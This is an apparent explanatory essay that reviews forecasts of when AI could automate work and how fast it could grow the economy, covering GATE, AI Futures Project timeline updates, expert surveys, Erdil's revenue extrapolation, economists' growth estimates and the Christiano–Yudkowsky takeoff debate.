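GATE includes the cost of expanding investment quickly, so data centres can't be built instantly. But in its basic version, AI takes over a task as soon as it can do it and there are computers to run it on. The model leaves out delays like the five years our accounting firm spends rebuilding its procedures. Adding such a delay would postpone the growth. It would probably also slow AI progress, because there would be less output to pay for chips.

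GATE and Davidson's model both assume that adopters are ready for AI. They are most useful for studying how quickly AI could transform an economy that was ready for it, but they can't be used to determine whether adopters would be ready.

### When AI will be able to do the work

The earliest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

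Their main evidence was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4 percent. However, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

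In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had moved the forecasts only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

A broader panel expects AGI much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The panel defined AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters,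 people with an excellent record of predicting events.

The experts' answers already looked slow on one near-term question. They expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours by May 8, before the survey closed. The panel's definition counts only AI that is on sale, which excludes a system that a developer keeps for its own researchers. A delayed release could therefore push back the panel's date even if the capability wasn't delayed.

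Some published figures for the gap between AI capability and use are misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour. It describes the later date as also requiring economic deployment, but both survey questions asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year gap shows how much people's forecasts change when they think about whole occupations instead of tasks, not how long firms will take to adopt AI.

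### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

Ege Erdil based his forecast on customer spending. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimated that people whose jobs can be done remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. He estimated that the annual revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average exponential rate.

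Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He preferred a curve in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years on that curve, compared with seven years at a constant rate. Erdil's median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years, or roughly 2045, and he gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten.

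The date changes with the revenue and threshold chosen. In 2025, a critic started from AI companies' yearly revenue of about $20 billion, which was tripling each year. If those companies capture a tenth of the value they create, automating $20 trillion of work would bring them $2 trillion. If their revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach that level in a little over four years, around the end of 2029.

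Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development through software alone, because researchers need computers for experiments and data from real work. He expected the large acceleration to come after AI had already automated much of the economy. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI after 2045 but thought the economy would then double every year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US growth above 5 percent as 2055 to 2060.

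It is unclear whether Erdil has since revised his 20-year median. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which tracks changes in researchers' forecasts up to April 2026, lists him among those who forecast the latest dates. His extrapolation is best read as a forecast from April 2025, because more than a year and a half of very fast progress has followed it.

### What economists expect for growth

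In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its effect on growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how far AI would advance by 2030, and how fast the US economy would grow at each level of progress.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI can shorten years of research to months or days and outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents. Robots can work in any home or factory. Respondents were told that the scenario described AI's abilities, and that regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into firms could still delay its use. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average.

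| Group | Growth expected in 2045–49 | Growth in 2045–49 if AI advances rapidly | Years to double at the rapid rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 20 |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent | 13 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent | 18 |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 16 |

None of these medians is close to the 19 percent yearly growth that would double output in four years. But Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 in the economists' rapid scenario than in their main forecast. The economists were very uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario, with a typical range of 1 to 7 percent a year.

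The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Respondents who expected the fastest growth by 2030 tended to emphasise scientific breakthroughs.

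Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain even if they knew exactly when AGI would arrive.

The economic models that Karger and colleagues review differ just as widely. In one by Daron Acemoglu, AI adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because much of the work it can help with has little value or is hard to automate reliably. In others, AI can do both ordinary work and research. The economy then uses some of its output to build more AI workers, which produce more output and better technology, so growth keeps accelerating. The models' results differ mostly because they assume AI can take over different shares of the work.

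The survey asked about growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49, so it could miss a sudden boom in the 2030s that ended before 2045. To estimate output in 2050, Karger and colleagues assumed that growth would change steadily between those periods. The economists also answered before most of the year's major AI advances, and their view of the technology may have changed since. Their argument about slow diffusion depends less on the latest models, but it assumes that AI won't make its own adoption much easier.

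### What the number of developers adds

None of these models treats the number of developers as a cause of sudden change. In Davidson's model, spreading the world's AI chips over a hundred companies would shrink the largest training run and so delay capable AI. But the acceleration comes from AI doing research, which could happen with many companies or one. GATE treats investment as a choice for the whole economy and doesn't model competing developers.

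The number of developers matters more clearly in the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano's argument depends on someone building and selling a slightly worse AI before the extremely capable one arrives. If the few companies able to do so all held back, growth could jump. In Yudkowsky's argument, a sudden takeoff causes concentration. If one project crosses a threshold first and improves very quickly, it leaves the others behind and ends up in control, even if a hundred developers had been competing the week before.
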